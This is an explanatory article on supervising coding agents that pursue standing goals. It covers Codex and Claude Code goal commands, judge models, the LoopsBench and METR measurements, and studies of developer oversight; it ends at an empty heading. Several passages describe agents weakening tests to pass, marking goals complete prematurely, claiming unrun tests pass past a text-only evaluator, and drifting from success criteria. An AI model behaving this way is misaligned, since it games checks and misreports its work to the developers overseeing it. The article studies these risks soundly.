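# How Developers' Work Changes When They Supervise Coding Agents That Pursue Standing Goals

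## From answering prompts to pursuing a standing goal

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and acts on the results to complete a software task. Two widely used agents are OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. At first, developers typed a request, read the response and typed the next request. Since spring 2026, both tools have also accepted a standing goal, an objective that the software stores outside any single prompt. The agent pursues this goal over many turns, for hours or days if necessary, until it meets a stop condition, which is a state that a machine or a person can check, such as "every test passes".

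### The developer's job and the agent's

Typing code is only part of a software developer's job. Developers also find out what users need, which is often not what they first asked for. They decide how the parts of a program should fit together, read a lot of other people's code, work out why programs fail, and take responsibility for a program once people depend on it.

Developers use tests and pull requests to check changes to code. A test is a small piece of code that runs part of a program and compares the result with the right answer. For example, a test might put two items in a shopping basket and check that the total equals the sum of their prices. Developers rerun their tests after each change to catch regressions, which are things that used to work and no longer do. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues and automatic checks examine before anyone merges it into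 the shared code. Both practices predate coding agents, but they matter more when a machine wrote the code, because they give people a way to reject work they did not do themselves.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and vendors charge by the token. The context window is the number of tokens the model can take into account at once. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic added to Claude Code on 9 November 2026, has a window of a million tokens and costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. The instructions, the files the agent has opened and the output of its commands all take up room in that window, so long jobs need memory outside it, usually in ordinary files on disk.

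A model by itself only produces text. The harness is the software around it that supplies tools, context and permissions, and runs the agent loop. In this loop, the model calls a tool (to open a file or run the tests, for example), reads the result, chooses the next step, and repeats until something stops it. *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, an OpenAI tutorial (Choi, 2026), lists the usual steps in Codex: plan, edit, run the tests and other tools, look at the results, repair what failed, update the notes, and repeat.

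The loop makes a large difference to what a model can do. *Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that the AI researcher Andrew Ng reported in March 2024. GPT-3.5 inside an agent loop solved up to 95.1% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, while the stronger GPT-4 solved 67.0% when answering in one go.

### One task, two ways of asking

Suppose an online shop has a slow checkout page. A developer using ordinary prompts asks the agent to speed it up. The agent finds a wasteful database query, fixes it and reports back. The developer runs the benchmark (a program that measures speed), sees that the slowest requests now take 135 milliseconds instead of 180, and asks again because the target is 120. After a few rounds, most of the developer's messages only tell the agent to "keep going" or "run the benchmark again". OpenAI uses the checkout example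 in its guide to Codex goals and treats these messages as a sign that a goal would fit better.

OpenAI sums up a prompt as "do this next thing" and a goal as "keep working until this outcome is true". With a standing goal, the developer states the target once, for example that 95% of checkout requests must finish in under 120 milliseconds on a named benchmark, with the correctness tests still passing. The agent keeps working if the 95th-percentile time is 135 milliseconds, or if it is 115 milliseconds but a test fails. If the benchmark won't run, the agent is supposed to report the obstacle and not declare success.

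Setting a standing goal takes more work from the developer at the start. A developer can write a prompt knowing only the next step, but before writing the goal, somebody has to know why 120 milliseconds is the right number, which benchmark resembles real customer use, and what must not break. That effort is wasted on small jobs. OpenAI advises against using goals for one-line edits or for requests like "Make this better", which don't define when the work is finished.

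### From a one-line script to a product feature

The ancestor of these features fits on one line. In July 2025 Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, published a technique named after the character in *The Simpsons*:

`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

This makes the command shell run the agent on a file of instructions in an endless loop, starting again each time the agent finishes. Each pass begins with an empty context window, so nothing from the previous pass remains in context. The agent reads a plan from disk, picks the most important item, works only on that, runs the tests, updates the plan and saves its work. Huntley insisted on one item per pass because the window held only about 170,000 tokens and results got worse as it filled.

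Huntley was using Ralph to build a new programming language and writes in the post that some mornings the code did not compile. Huntley then had to choose between discarding the work and writing new prompts to rescue it. A serious human error in the specification gave one keyword two conflicting meanings, and Huntley did not notice for a month. Ralph's loop also lacks an exit condition, which a standing goal needs, so a person has to decide when to stop it.

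The technique became more useful as models got better at staying on task. Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, dates the turning point for coding to November 2025; Choi puts it in December, with the release of GPT-5.2. In February 2026, Choi described giving Codex an empty project and a specification for a design tool. The agent worked for about 25 hours without interruption, used some 13 million tokens and produced about 30,000 lines of code. This was a vendor's demonstration, and Choi called it an experiment and said the result was not ready for production. Codex had no goal command yet, so Choi kept the agent on course with four text files: the specification, a plan with checkpoints, working instructions and a running log. A goal feature now does much of what Choi set up by hand with these files.

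Between March and May 2026, the vendors built the idea into their tools. Claude Code's `/loop` command, which reruns a prompt at a fixed interval, came first, in March. The Decoder's *Anthropic turns Claude Code into a background worker with local scheduled tasks* gives the example of checking error logs every few hours and proposing fixes. On 30 April, a new version of Codex added `/goal`, which Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, described as OpenAI's version of the Ralph loop. Unlike the original loop, it stops when Codex judges the goal complete or has used up its token budget, a cap on the text the model may process.

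Claude Code got its own `/goal` command in the week of 11 May. Anthropic's *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026* (2026) gives a simple example of a standing goal, "all tests in test/auth pass and the lint step is clean". (Linting automatically checks for sloppy or suspicious code.) Hermes and other harnesses added the command the same month. On 21 May, OpenAI made goals generally available in Codex and promised that the agent would keep working "even across hours or days", according to the announcement reproduced by gihyo.jp (2026).

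The name "loop engineering" came after the features. In an interview published on 2 June, Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, said "I don't prompt Claude anymore" and "My job is to write loops". On 7 June Peter Steinberger, author of the agent OpenClaw, told developers in a post that they "should be designing loops that prompt your agents". Lulla and colleagues report that the post had more than eight million views by mid-July. Also on 7 June, Osmani (2026) named the practice in *Loop Engineering* and defined it as "replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent". Loop engineering means designing the system that starts, checks and restarts agents, instead of prompting them by hand. Osmani placed it "one floor above the harness", but also expressed scepticism and warned about token costs in the opening paragraph. By 17 July Steinberger was asking whether everyone had shifted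 from loops to "graphs", and a day later the engineer Hamel Husain declared loop engineering dead.

### What the developer hands over

By then, "loop" referred to several different arrangements. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), published by the Claude Code team on 30 June, sorts them into four kinds, ordered by how much the developer hands over. Osmani shared the classification with a wider audience in July.

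| Kind of loop | What starts it | What ends it | What the developer hands over | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-based | A prompt from the developer | The agent judges that it has finished or needs more information | The check | Add a "like" button |
| Goal-based | A prompt that states the goal | The goal holds, or the agent reaches its limit of turns | The stop condition | Raise a page's speed score to 90, in at most five tries |
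| Time-based | A clock | The developer cancels it, or the work runs out | The trigger | Every five minutes, look at a pull request and deal with review comments |
| Proactive | An event or a schedule, with nobody present | Each task ends at its own goal; the routine runs until someone turns it off | The prompt | Every hour, collect new bug reports and fix them |

Two entries in the fourth column are easy to misread. In a turn-based loop, the developer still looks at the result after every turn. Anthropic suggests handing over the routine checks by writing out the steps (open the page, click the button, look for error messages) for the agent to go through before it gives the work back. In a goal-based loop, the developer still writes the stop condition, but the software decides whether it has been met, using a second model that checks each time the agent tries to stop.

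Developers can also combine these kinds. Osmani (2026), in *Practical Loop Engineering*, describes a loop that checks for newly reported bugs every 24 hours and, when it finds one, sets a goal to fix it. A lower row does not always mean more risk. An agent that summarises messages every morning needs less trust than one with a goal to rework the payment system overnight. Osmani readily delegates documentation and test coverage but closely watches anything that touches authentication, security or finance, whichever command started the work.

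### Old machinery, unpredictable worker

Many experienced engineers were unimpressed. One reaction collected by Lulla and colleagues calls loops "a renamed cron job", after the decades-old utility that runs commands at set times. That is nearly literally true of `/loop`, which uses standard cron expressions. Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, read roughly 210 replies from practitioners and concluded that most of their concrete examples were cron jobs or event triggers that started a more capable worker. Pacheco's *Loop Engineering* describes the renaming as "Then Ralph got a suit". Some developers suspect that AI companies like the practice because it uses a lot of tokens, which the companies sell. Orosz also thought that building in `/loop` and `/goal` had already made loop engineering nearly obsolete as a separate skill outside AI infrastructure.

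The best reply came from a commenter in Orosz's discussion thread, who agreed with much of this but said the agent doing the work was new. An ordinary scheduled job runs the same script every night, and when it fails, someone can read the script to find out why. A coding agent is non-deterministic, so the same instruction can lead to different changes on different nights. If told to make the failing tests pass, it might repair the program on Monday and weaken a test on Tuesday. It therefore needs guardrails that nobody had to build for a nightly backup.

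The sceptics are right about the machinery, at least for loops started by a clock or an event. Their criticism applies less well to standing goals, because cron determines when a job starts but doesn't check whether it is done. For the developer's work, the reply to the sceptics matters more than their complaint, because someone has to design and maintain the guardrails. Lulla and colleagues found no systematic evidence for the claimed benefits in the practitioners' writing, and much of the agreement among those writers traces back to Osmani's posts. The researchers could confirm autonomous loops in fewer than 1% of the open-source projects they searched.

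Practitioners disagree about what the developer's role becomes. In Cherny's view, the job is now to write loops, while Choi expects agents to free people for design, architecture and product decisions. Both work for companies that sell coding agents. Osmani holds that developers remain responsible for verification, because nobody is watching when an unattended loop makes mistakes. In *The Coming Loop*, Ronacher (2026) reports good results with loops for porting code and for performance experiments, but little success with code meant to last. When the harness determines that the work is finished, Ronacher writes, "I'm not sure what my role even is." If an agent can pursue a goal for days without being prompted, it is unclear what work is left for the developer and what that work is worth.

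## How the software keeps an agent working on one goal

A language model stops once it has written its reply. To keep an agent on one goal overnight, the harness has to store the goal, start each new turn without a person's input, and determine when the work is finished. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and handing back control, which can include dozens of tool calls. Codex, Claude Code, Hermes and the Ralph loop handle these tasks differently, and each design allows a different kind of mistake.

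### The life of a goal in Codex

Codex attaches the goal to a thread, which is one continuing conversation with the agent. A goal to speed up the checkout page therefore doesn't affect another thread where the same developer is fixing the login form. Codex stores the objective along with the goal's state, its budget and a running account of progress. OpenAI chose the thread over global memory or project-wide instructions because the thread already holds the evidence: the files the agent opened, the commands it ran, the changes it made and the logs it saw.

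At any moment the goal is in one of four states.

| State | What puts the goal there | What Codex does |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The developer or the model starts a goal, or the developer resumes one | Starts new turns whenever the thread is free |
| Paused | The developer pauses or interrupts the work | Waits |
| Complete | The model marks it complete after checking the evidence | Stops |
| Budget-limited | The budget runs out | Summarises progress and obstacles, names the next useful step, and stops |

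The developer can also clear a goal, which removes it. The model can only start a goal and mark it complete, so it can't pause one that is going badly. The model can still end the run by marking the goal complete before the work is done.

Suppose the checkout agent finishes a turn with the 95th-percentile time at 135 milliseconds, against a target of 120. Codex automatically starts another turn only if the thread is idle with no other work pending, the developer hasn't queued a message, and the goal is still active and within budget. The new turn begins with a continuation prompt, which repeats the objective and requires an audit before completion. To prevent empty turns, Codex doesn't continue after work that only produces a plan, and if a continuation turn makes no tool calls, it holds back the next one. Otherwise an agent with nothing left to try could use up its whole budget reporting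 that it was still working.

In the audit, the model has to compare the objective with concrete evidence, such as changed files, test results or benchmark output. OpenAI gives the example of a goal to reproduce *Deep Hedging*, a finance paper about trading strategies learned by neural networks. Codex rebuilt the pricing calculations, trained new strategies and came close to several of the published results. But the paper does not supply the random seeds, the generated training data or the saved models, so nobody could replay the original experiment exactly. The goal therefore required a report that separated reproduced, approximate and blocked results.

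That example comes from the vendor. An obvious weakness of the design is that the model audits its own work, so if it misread the benchmark while working, it may misread it again while checking.

### A second model, a judge, or no judge at all

After each turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a separate small, fast model, which returns one of three verdicts with a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", the agent gets the reason as guidance for its next turn. "Met" clears the goal, and "impossible" clears it and records a failure. OpenAI's guide lists no equivalent of "impossible" for Codex. A blocked Codex agent is supposed to stop and report what is blocking it.

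Anthropic points out that this evaluator cannot run commands or open files, so it has access only to what the agent has brought into the conversation. It can read the test output if the agent ran the tests, but if the agent only wrote that they pass, it has little evidence beyond that claim. A developer who wants a stricter check can add a Stop hook, a script that runs whenever the agent tries to end a turn and blocks it until the check passes. However, according to Anthropic, Claude Code overrides the hook after eight consecutive blocks, so a turn can still end with the check failing.

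Long runs can also fail because of routine problems, and much of Claude Code's goal feature handles these. If the connection drops, Claude Code retries up to three times and then pauses the goal. It clears the goal when the credit balance runs out, and the developer has to set it again after adding credit. If a long test run is still going in the background when a turn ends, Claude Code delays the evaluation, and after 30 minutes it prompts the agent to check whether the job is stuck. When an agent goes several turns without using a tool, Claude Code stops starting new turns automatically until the developer steps in.

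Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, also has a judge but gives it much less to read. According to Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)*, the judge gets the goal, a list of the agent's background processes, and roughly the last four kilobytes of the agent's latest response, or about 700 words. By default, the judge is the same model as the agent, run in a separate call, so it reviews the work afresh but will probably miss many of the same problems. If the call to the judge fails, Hermes treats the verdict as "continue". A default limit of 20 turns ends runs that would otherwise go on forever, including those where the judge keeps asking for more after the work is done, but the developer has to notice when the judge accepts unfinished work.

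Hermes has a stricter option, the quality gate, which is a command that must succeed before the judge evaluates the goal. If the gate is the test suite, a failing test keeps the goal open however confident the agent's summary sounds, and the end of the test output becomes the agent's next prompt. By default, the goal pauses after three failed retries.

The original Ralph loop has no judge, so a person has to look at the files and decide whether the program is good enough.

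### When the context window fills up

A run that lasts a day can produce more text than even a million-token window holds. Codex, Claude Code and Hermes handle this through compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of the conversation with a shorter version. Codex does this by default when the conversation fills 90% of the window, according to *LOOPSBENCH* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Compaction doesn't remove the goal, because the harness stores it separately. Hermes, for example, keeps it in a session database, so a developer can close the laptop and resume the next day.

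Compaction loses detail, such as the exact error message from the third hour or the reason the agent rejected a particular fix. It can also weaken the final check. Once a summary replaces the test output with "all correctness tests passed", neither the agent nor an evaluator can see that output, so the safe course is to rerun the tests at the end. In Claude Code, the goal ends if compaction can't clear a context overflow. The Hermes judge reads so little that its context window is hardly a problem, but it may miss a failure that the agent mentioned early in a long response.

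Ralph starts every pass with a fresh context, which avoids garbled summaries and the clutter of old dead ends. But the agent loses everything it didn't write down. If one pass tries a new database index and finds that it slows down orders, the next pass may try the same index again unless the agent recorded the result. The agent also has to reread the relevant code at the start of each pass, and the developer pays for those tokens every time.

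Claude Code also has dynamic workflows, in which a coordinating session gives parts of the job to worker agents, each with its own narrower context, so that no single conversation has to hold everything. But a worker that sees only the code for discounts may not know how its change affected the shopping basket, so something has to keep track of finished work when the workers return.

### LoopsBench and the problem of keeping finished work finished

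Li and colleagues built LoopsBench, released in August 2026, to test whether agents can keep track in this way. It has 112 tasks: 57 university programming projects, 29 sequences of pull requests from open-source repositories, and 26 lines of research in which each paper's code builds on earlier code. The tasks are divided into more than 5,300 units that can be tested separately, and a graph for each task shows which units depend on which. For example, in an online shop, discount codes would depend on the basket, and the basket would depend on the product catalogue.

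Let $D(v)$ be the set of units that unit $v$ directly depends on, and $C_t$ the set of units whose tests all pass at time $t$. Unit $v$ is ready at that time if

$$v \notin C_t \quad \text{and} \quad D(v) \subseteq C_t.$$

A unit is ready if it is unfinished and everything it depends on is finished. Its tests start to count only when it is ready. Once they pass, they keep counting until the end of the run, so if an agent breaks the basket while adding discount codes, that is recorded as a regression. The agent can read and run the tests at any time, but it doesn't learn which ones currently count or how its snapshots scored. A task is resolved only if every test passes at the end. The time limits run up to 24 hours.

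The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, resolved 19 of 112 tasks (16.96%) when the agent ran once and stopped by itself. It resolved 28 (25.00%) with outer continuation, in which the benchmark restarts the agent in a fresh session, with the same files and whatever work remains, for up to three rounds by default. So almost a third of the final successes came from restarting the agent after it had stopped. Giving the whole setup three attempts at each task raised the success rate only to 26.79%, which suggests that bad luck explains few of the failures.

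The average combines very different results for coursework and real projects. Without continuation, Opus 4.7 resolved 14 of the 57 university projects but only one of the 29 pull-request sequences, which are the benchmark's closest match to a professional developer's work. Results also varied by harness: with continuation on, GPT-5.4's ranged from 7.14% in a minimal open-source harness to 18.75% in Codex.

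Li and colleagues also ran four of the loop designs and counted regression events, meaning snapshots of the code in which at least one test went from passing to failing.

| Loop | Model, from the run's label | Tasks resolved | Regression events per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex goal | GPT-5.5 | 20.59% | 0.34 |
| Claude Code goal | Opus 4.6 | 17.65% | 0.13 |
| Claude Code dynamic workflows | Opus 4.8 | 24.11% | 0.36 |
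| Ralph | Opus 4.7 | 7.84% | 0.17 |

None of the four designs in the table eliminated regressions, including the one that gives each worker a fresh, narrow context. The table can't be used to rank the loops, because every row has a different model and the dynamic workflow run covered all 112 tasks while the others covered 102. Ralph's regression figure may also look better than it should, since a loop that finishes little has little to break. Ralph's low success rate is harder to attribute to the model, because Opus 4.7 did best of all in Claude Code with outer continuation, although the two setups differed in other ways.

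These scores are already old. Li and colleagues date Opus 4.7 to February 2026 and GPT-5.5 to April, and they didn't test Claude Fable 5.2 or any GPT-6 model. Scores rose quickly across the models they did test. In Codex with continuation, GPT-5 (August 2025) resolved 8.04% of tasks and GPT-5.5 resolved 21.43%. Today's models would very probably do better than 25%. The newer GPT-6 Astra has been tested on a different benchmark, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, which has 196 checkpoints across 36 problems and tracks whether the code stays correct and clean. It solved 16.33% of the checkpoints under the strict scoring and 69.39% under the most lenient. The two benchmarks' percentages aren't comparable, but long chains of dependent work are evidently still not easy for the next generation of models.

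### What METR's time horizon measures

The best-known measure of how well AI agents handle long tasks comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

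METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If $t$ is the human time and $h$ the horizon, the curve has the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $p$ is the agent's chance of success and $\beta$ sets how steeply it falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is exactly one half. Asking for more reliability shortens the horizon, and if $\beta$ were 1, the horizon for 80% success would be a quarter of the one for 50%.

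In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 196.5 days, or every 165 days on the original set of tasks when counting only models from 2023 onwards. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evaluations of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that the update added tasks that take people far longer and found some capabilities still improving exponentially.

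The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no person had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 10 hours could be anything from about 4 to 23. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

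### Leaving an agent alone on a real project

A 10-hour horizon means that the tasks would take a person about 10 hours. METR explicitly rejects reading it as the time a developer can leave an agent alone. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, so an agent might need only two or three hours. Choi's 25-hour Codex run and the 20-hour limit in Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, a benchmark with tasks like rewriting the version-control program git in another language, are agent running times and shouldn't be read as horizons. They show that an agent can keep running that long, which depends on its harness and budget.

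Few developers would leave a colleague unsupervised with a 50% success rate, and retrying helps less than one might hope. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The developer doesn't know in advance which group a new task belongs to. Real projects also combine tasks, and if a feature needs five steps in a row, each with an independent 50% chance of success, all five succeed about 3% of the time. Good tests between the steps improve those odds a lot, because the agent can repair a failure before building on it.

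METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, because they are self-contained and software can score the results. The people who set the human times had no prior context, like new hires, so somebody who knows the code might finish a 2-hour task much faster. Agents did worse on messier tasks in METR's original study, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of relying only on automatic scoring. The November update included some tasks that call for judgment. In the two that Newsroom America describes, METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

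A standing goal with a good automatic check resembles the tasks agents do best on. But someone has to write the check, and it covers only what that person thought of. An agent can bring the checkout page under 120 milliseconds with every test passing and still leave code that the next developer can't safely change.

Figures from inside the AI companies suggest that agents can handle much shorter tasks in daily work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work with a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That horizon is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts those figures at roughly 12 and 9 minutes. The 26.7 hours were extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, not measured by METR, and critics objected that some of the internal tasks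 may have been impossible for anyone, which would lower the companies' figures. The exact ratios are therefore unreliable, but even if they are ten times too large, a developer who relied on the benchmark horizon would leave the agent alone for far too long.

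## What a supervising developer does, stage by stage

A developer who gives an agent a goal to pursue overnight still has to decide what to ask for, when to check on it, and what to do with the result. Supervision is all the human work around a delegated task, including planning, watching, reviewing, correcting and recording lessons. The most detailed account of how developers do this starts from work on supervising machines that long predates language models.

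### Sheridan's five stages

The engineer Thomas Sheridan studied people who oversee automated machines such as aircraft autopilots and industrial robots. He called their work human supervisory control and divided it into five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn.

An operator who sends an underwater robot to inspect a pipeline first decides which stretch to inspect and how close the robot may go (plan), then enters the route as commands the robot can execute (teach). While the robot moves, the operator watches its position and camera feed (monitor). If it drifts, the operator corrects the route or takes the controls (intervene). Afterwards, the operator works out what to do differently next time (learn).

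Two loops connect the stages. A correction takes the operator from intervening back to teaching, which can happen many times in one mission. The operator also uses what they learn to plan the next mission.

Unlike the robot, which follows the route it receives, a coding agent largely decides how to reach the goal. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) examines how well Sheridan's stages fit this kind of delegation.

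### Seven stages for coding agents

The researchers, most of them at the South Korean university KAIST, observed 19 experienced developers. Each developer brought a task from a real project, such as fixing order bugs in a trading system or moving a blog to a new database. The developers worked for about 40 minutes with their usual agent, thinking aloud, and then drew a diagram of how they supervise. The researchers built a framework from the first eight sessions and revised it as they compared it with the other eleven, and the final version has seven stages.

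| Stage | Sheridan's counterpart | What the developer does | What can come next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Plan, and the first round of Teach | Sets the goal, the limits and the success criteria | Monitor or Wait |
| Monitor | Monitor | Follows the agent's work as it happens | Wait, Review, or stop the agent and return to Plan |
| Wait | None | Leaves the agent running and does something else | Monitor or Review |
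| Review | Part of Monitor | Compares the finished work with what was wanted | Teach, Manual fix, Update assets or a new Plan |
| Teach | Teach, after an intervention | Tells the agent what to correct | Monitor or Wait, then Review |
| Manual fix | Intervene, by taking control | Changes the code by hand | Review |
| Update assets | Learn | Writes lessons into files that guide later work | A new Plan |

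The first teaching step merged into planning because a coding agent can act on a plan written in ordinary sentences, whereas the underwater robot needs someone to translate its operator's intentions into commands. One participant said, "I did planning, and the planning itself was the teaching." Teaching remains a separate stage only for corrections. Skipping the translation saves a step, but developers lose a chance to notice that the plan is vague. They partly made up for this by reviewing the plan several times before letting the agent start, often asking the agent itself to criticise it.

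Review is a separate stage because participants treated it as different from watching. One said that a plan can't capture everything the developer wants, so the agent fills the gaps by guessing, and the developer can see those guesses only in the result. Review usually takes more than one pass. Another participant first checked how many acceptance tests passed, then tried the feature by hand, clicking around more or less at random.

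Participants also insisted that waiting was different from monitoring. While waiting, some planned the next task or looked after another agent, and one watched YouTube. Many alternated between the two, reading the agent's output for a while, leaving, and stopping the run if something looked badly wrong when they came back.

Manual fixes were mostly small changes that would have taken longer to explain to the agent than to make. Updating assets, such as an instruction file or the project's documentation, is optional. Sheridan's operator learns by understanding the machine better, but a coding agent may begin its next session with no memory of the last one, so developers write the lesson into these files.

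A standing goal automates some of these loops. When Claude Code's evaluator returns "not yet met" with a reason, it does a small round of reviewing and teaching that a developer would otherwise have done. The developer may then review only once, at the end, and have far more work to check. The KAIST sessions were too short to show what that is like. Thinking aloud may also have changed how participants worked, and the researchers explained Sheridan's framework to them before they drew their diagrams, so some resemblance to it was to be expected. The framework is useful for describing what developers do, but it doesn't show which way of supervising works best.

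### What developers discuss on Reddit

Park and colleagues next used the seven stages to analyse Reddit discussions from 17 May to 17 August 2026, just after the goal commands arrived. They began with 41,757 posts from three forums, one each for Claude Code, Codex and experienced developers. A language model removed irrelevant posts and tagged passages about supervision. The researchers then kept the 102 threads with the most tagged passages, which contained 12,912 comments.

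They developed their categories by closely reading 30 of those threads, chosen at random, and marking 1,114 excerpts. Of these, 366 were about review, 230 about updating assets, 204 about planning, 127 about teaching, 74 about waiting, 73 about monitoring and 40 about manual fixes.

These numbers measure how much developers discuss each stage, not how long they spend on it. Waiting may fill most of a long run but give people little to write about, and few would start a thread about correcting a typo by hand. The selection also favoured threads in which many people described their methods in detail, and only six of the 102 came from the forum for experienced developers. So the counts are decent evidence that these developers have a lot to say about reviewing, but not that it takes up a third of their day.

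One of three recurring demands in the full set of threads was keeping the agent's work in line with what the developer wanted. Agents changed the success criteria partway through, added features nobody had requested, or got stuck. Correcting them could make these problems worse. One developer described long sessions in which the agent "starts building on its own previous assumptions" as fixes accumulated, which is a worry for a goal that runs for two days.

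Developers also had to enforce standards beyond finishing the task. They complained of working code that was repetitive or cluttered with unnecessary safety checks, even when good tests were in place. Finally, they had to keep understanding code they hadn't written, and some wrote the hardest parts themselves for that reason.

Many developers coped by putting more effort into the plan, hoping to have less to correct later. A single developer reported that a well-structured plan let agents run for days without interruption and return clean code.

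They also passed some of the supervision to other software. One developer had agents watch for agents that had got stuck. Another built a relay that carries messages between Claude and Codex, and that freezes and alerts a person if anything odd happens. Several preferred hooks to written rules, because an agent can overlook a rule once its context fills up, but a hook runs every time. One hook ran the most relevant test after each edit, so that the agent learned of a failure before building on the broken code.

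The last strategy was to turn repeated corrections into lasting files and tools. One developer, tired of writing the same review comments, built an automatic check for those faults. Another kept a file of the agent's mistakes and told the agent to add to it. These files and tools take time to set up and maintain, and Park and colleagues didn't measure whether they saved more time than they took. The researchers suggest testing whether extra planning reduces later correction.

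### The shortcuts

A study by three Microsoft researchers, published in June 2026, is more revealing about the corners developers cut. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, report hour-long interviews with 17 developers, most of whom used agents daily. They identified four forms of oversight:

- **A priori control** means setting up the agent before giving it any task, for example by listing files it must never delete.
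- **Co-planning** means working out the approach together with the agent. Developers split the job into small pieces and sometimes wrote a fragment of the code themselves to show what they meant.
- **Real-time monitoring** means watching the agent work and interrupting it if necessary.
- **Post hoc review** means checking and correcting the result.

Several developers felt they had little control over what the agent did, despite all the settings. They couldn't tell in advance how much detail it needed, and ended up spelling out things that would be obvious to a colleague. Redirecting an agent mid-task often failed, so one developer would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. After each correction, developers felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed something else.

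Developers coped with the volume by taking four shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done, and passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and changes for anything that looked wrong. They also trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know, where they were least able to catch its mistakes. One developer felt more confident when two different agents agreed.

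Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. But the shortcut of reading only the test results matters more with standing goals. A developer who takes it can still decide to look at the code. If the stop condition is that the tests pass, the software relies on the results automatically and ends the run. One participant argued that if the tests captured everything the designers wanted, nobody would need to look at the code. That is true, but the condition is very hard to meet, and the same participant wanted humans to take full responsibility for the tests.

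Developers also checked more carefully when more was at stake. One read and approved every line of code that had to work inside a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" when building a demonstration.

These interviews took place in July and August 2025, before the November 2025 models and well before the goal commands. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most participants had generous token limits. Participants mainly gave agents small tasks and rarely monitored them in real time. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the agents finished such tasks before watching seemed worthwhile. The KAIST developers, by contrast, treated monitoring as a regular part of the job. It is therefore hard to say how much monitoring is normal, and harder to say how much a two-day run needs.

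### What the 82% figure measured

Writers on this subject often cite a survey in which 82% of developers said they spent less time writing code. For example, *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) uses it as evidence of a shift towards increasingly autonomous development, but doesn't give the survey's dates. The figure comes from *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026), which collected its data in October 2024 and April 2025, when the most common tools were GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT.

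Vella and Blincoe sent professional software engineers two questionnaires six months apart. The first had 158 eligible respondents and the second had 101, with 95 people answering both. Respondents rated whether they felt they spent more or less time on each of six tasks when using an AI assistant, on a five-point scale from "much less" to "much more". In the second round, 82% felt they spent less time writing code. The share was already 80% in the first round, so this shift did not happen during the study.

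Nobody recorded hours, and the sample left out engineers who had given up on the tools. New Zealand, where both researchers work, accounted for 41% of the first group and 48% of the second. The survey is decent evidence that people who used AI assistants in early 2025 felt they were typing less code, but it provides no evidence about agents that pursue a goal for days.

It is less clear where the saved time went. On a scale where 3 means "about the same", reviewing code averaged 3.15 in the second round and testing stayed below 3. Among people who answered both times, no single task changed by a statistically significant amount, but the balance moved from creating code (designing, writing and refactoring) towards verifying it (reviewing, testing and debugging).

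Vella and Blincoe suggest that engineers may not count checking an assistant's output as "testing" or "code review". They propose a separate category, supervisory engineering work, for directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting its errors. This matches people's free-text answers, but the questionnaire didn't measure time spent on this work, so the idea remains a hypothesis.

People can evidently feel more productive while finding the work more fragmented. In both rounds, 84% of respondents said their productivity had improved. But among those who answered twice, the share who said the tools had worsened their concentration, mental effort or feedback rose from 14% to 27%. Concentration was the most common complaint in that group.

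### Waiting, and running several agents at once

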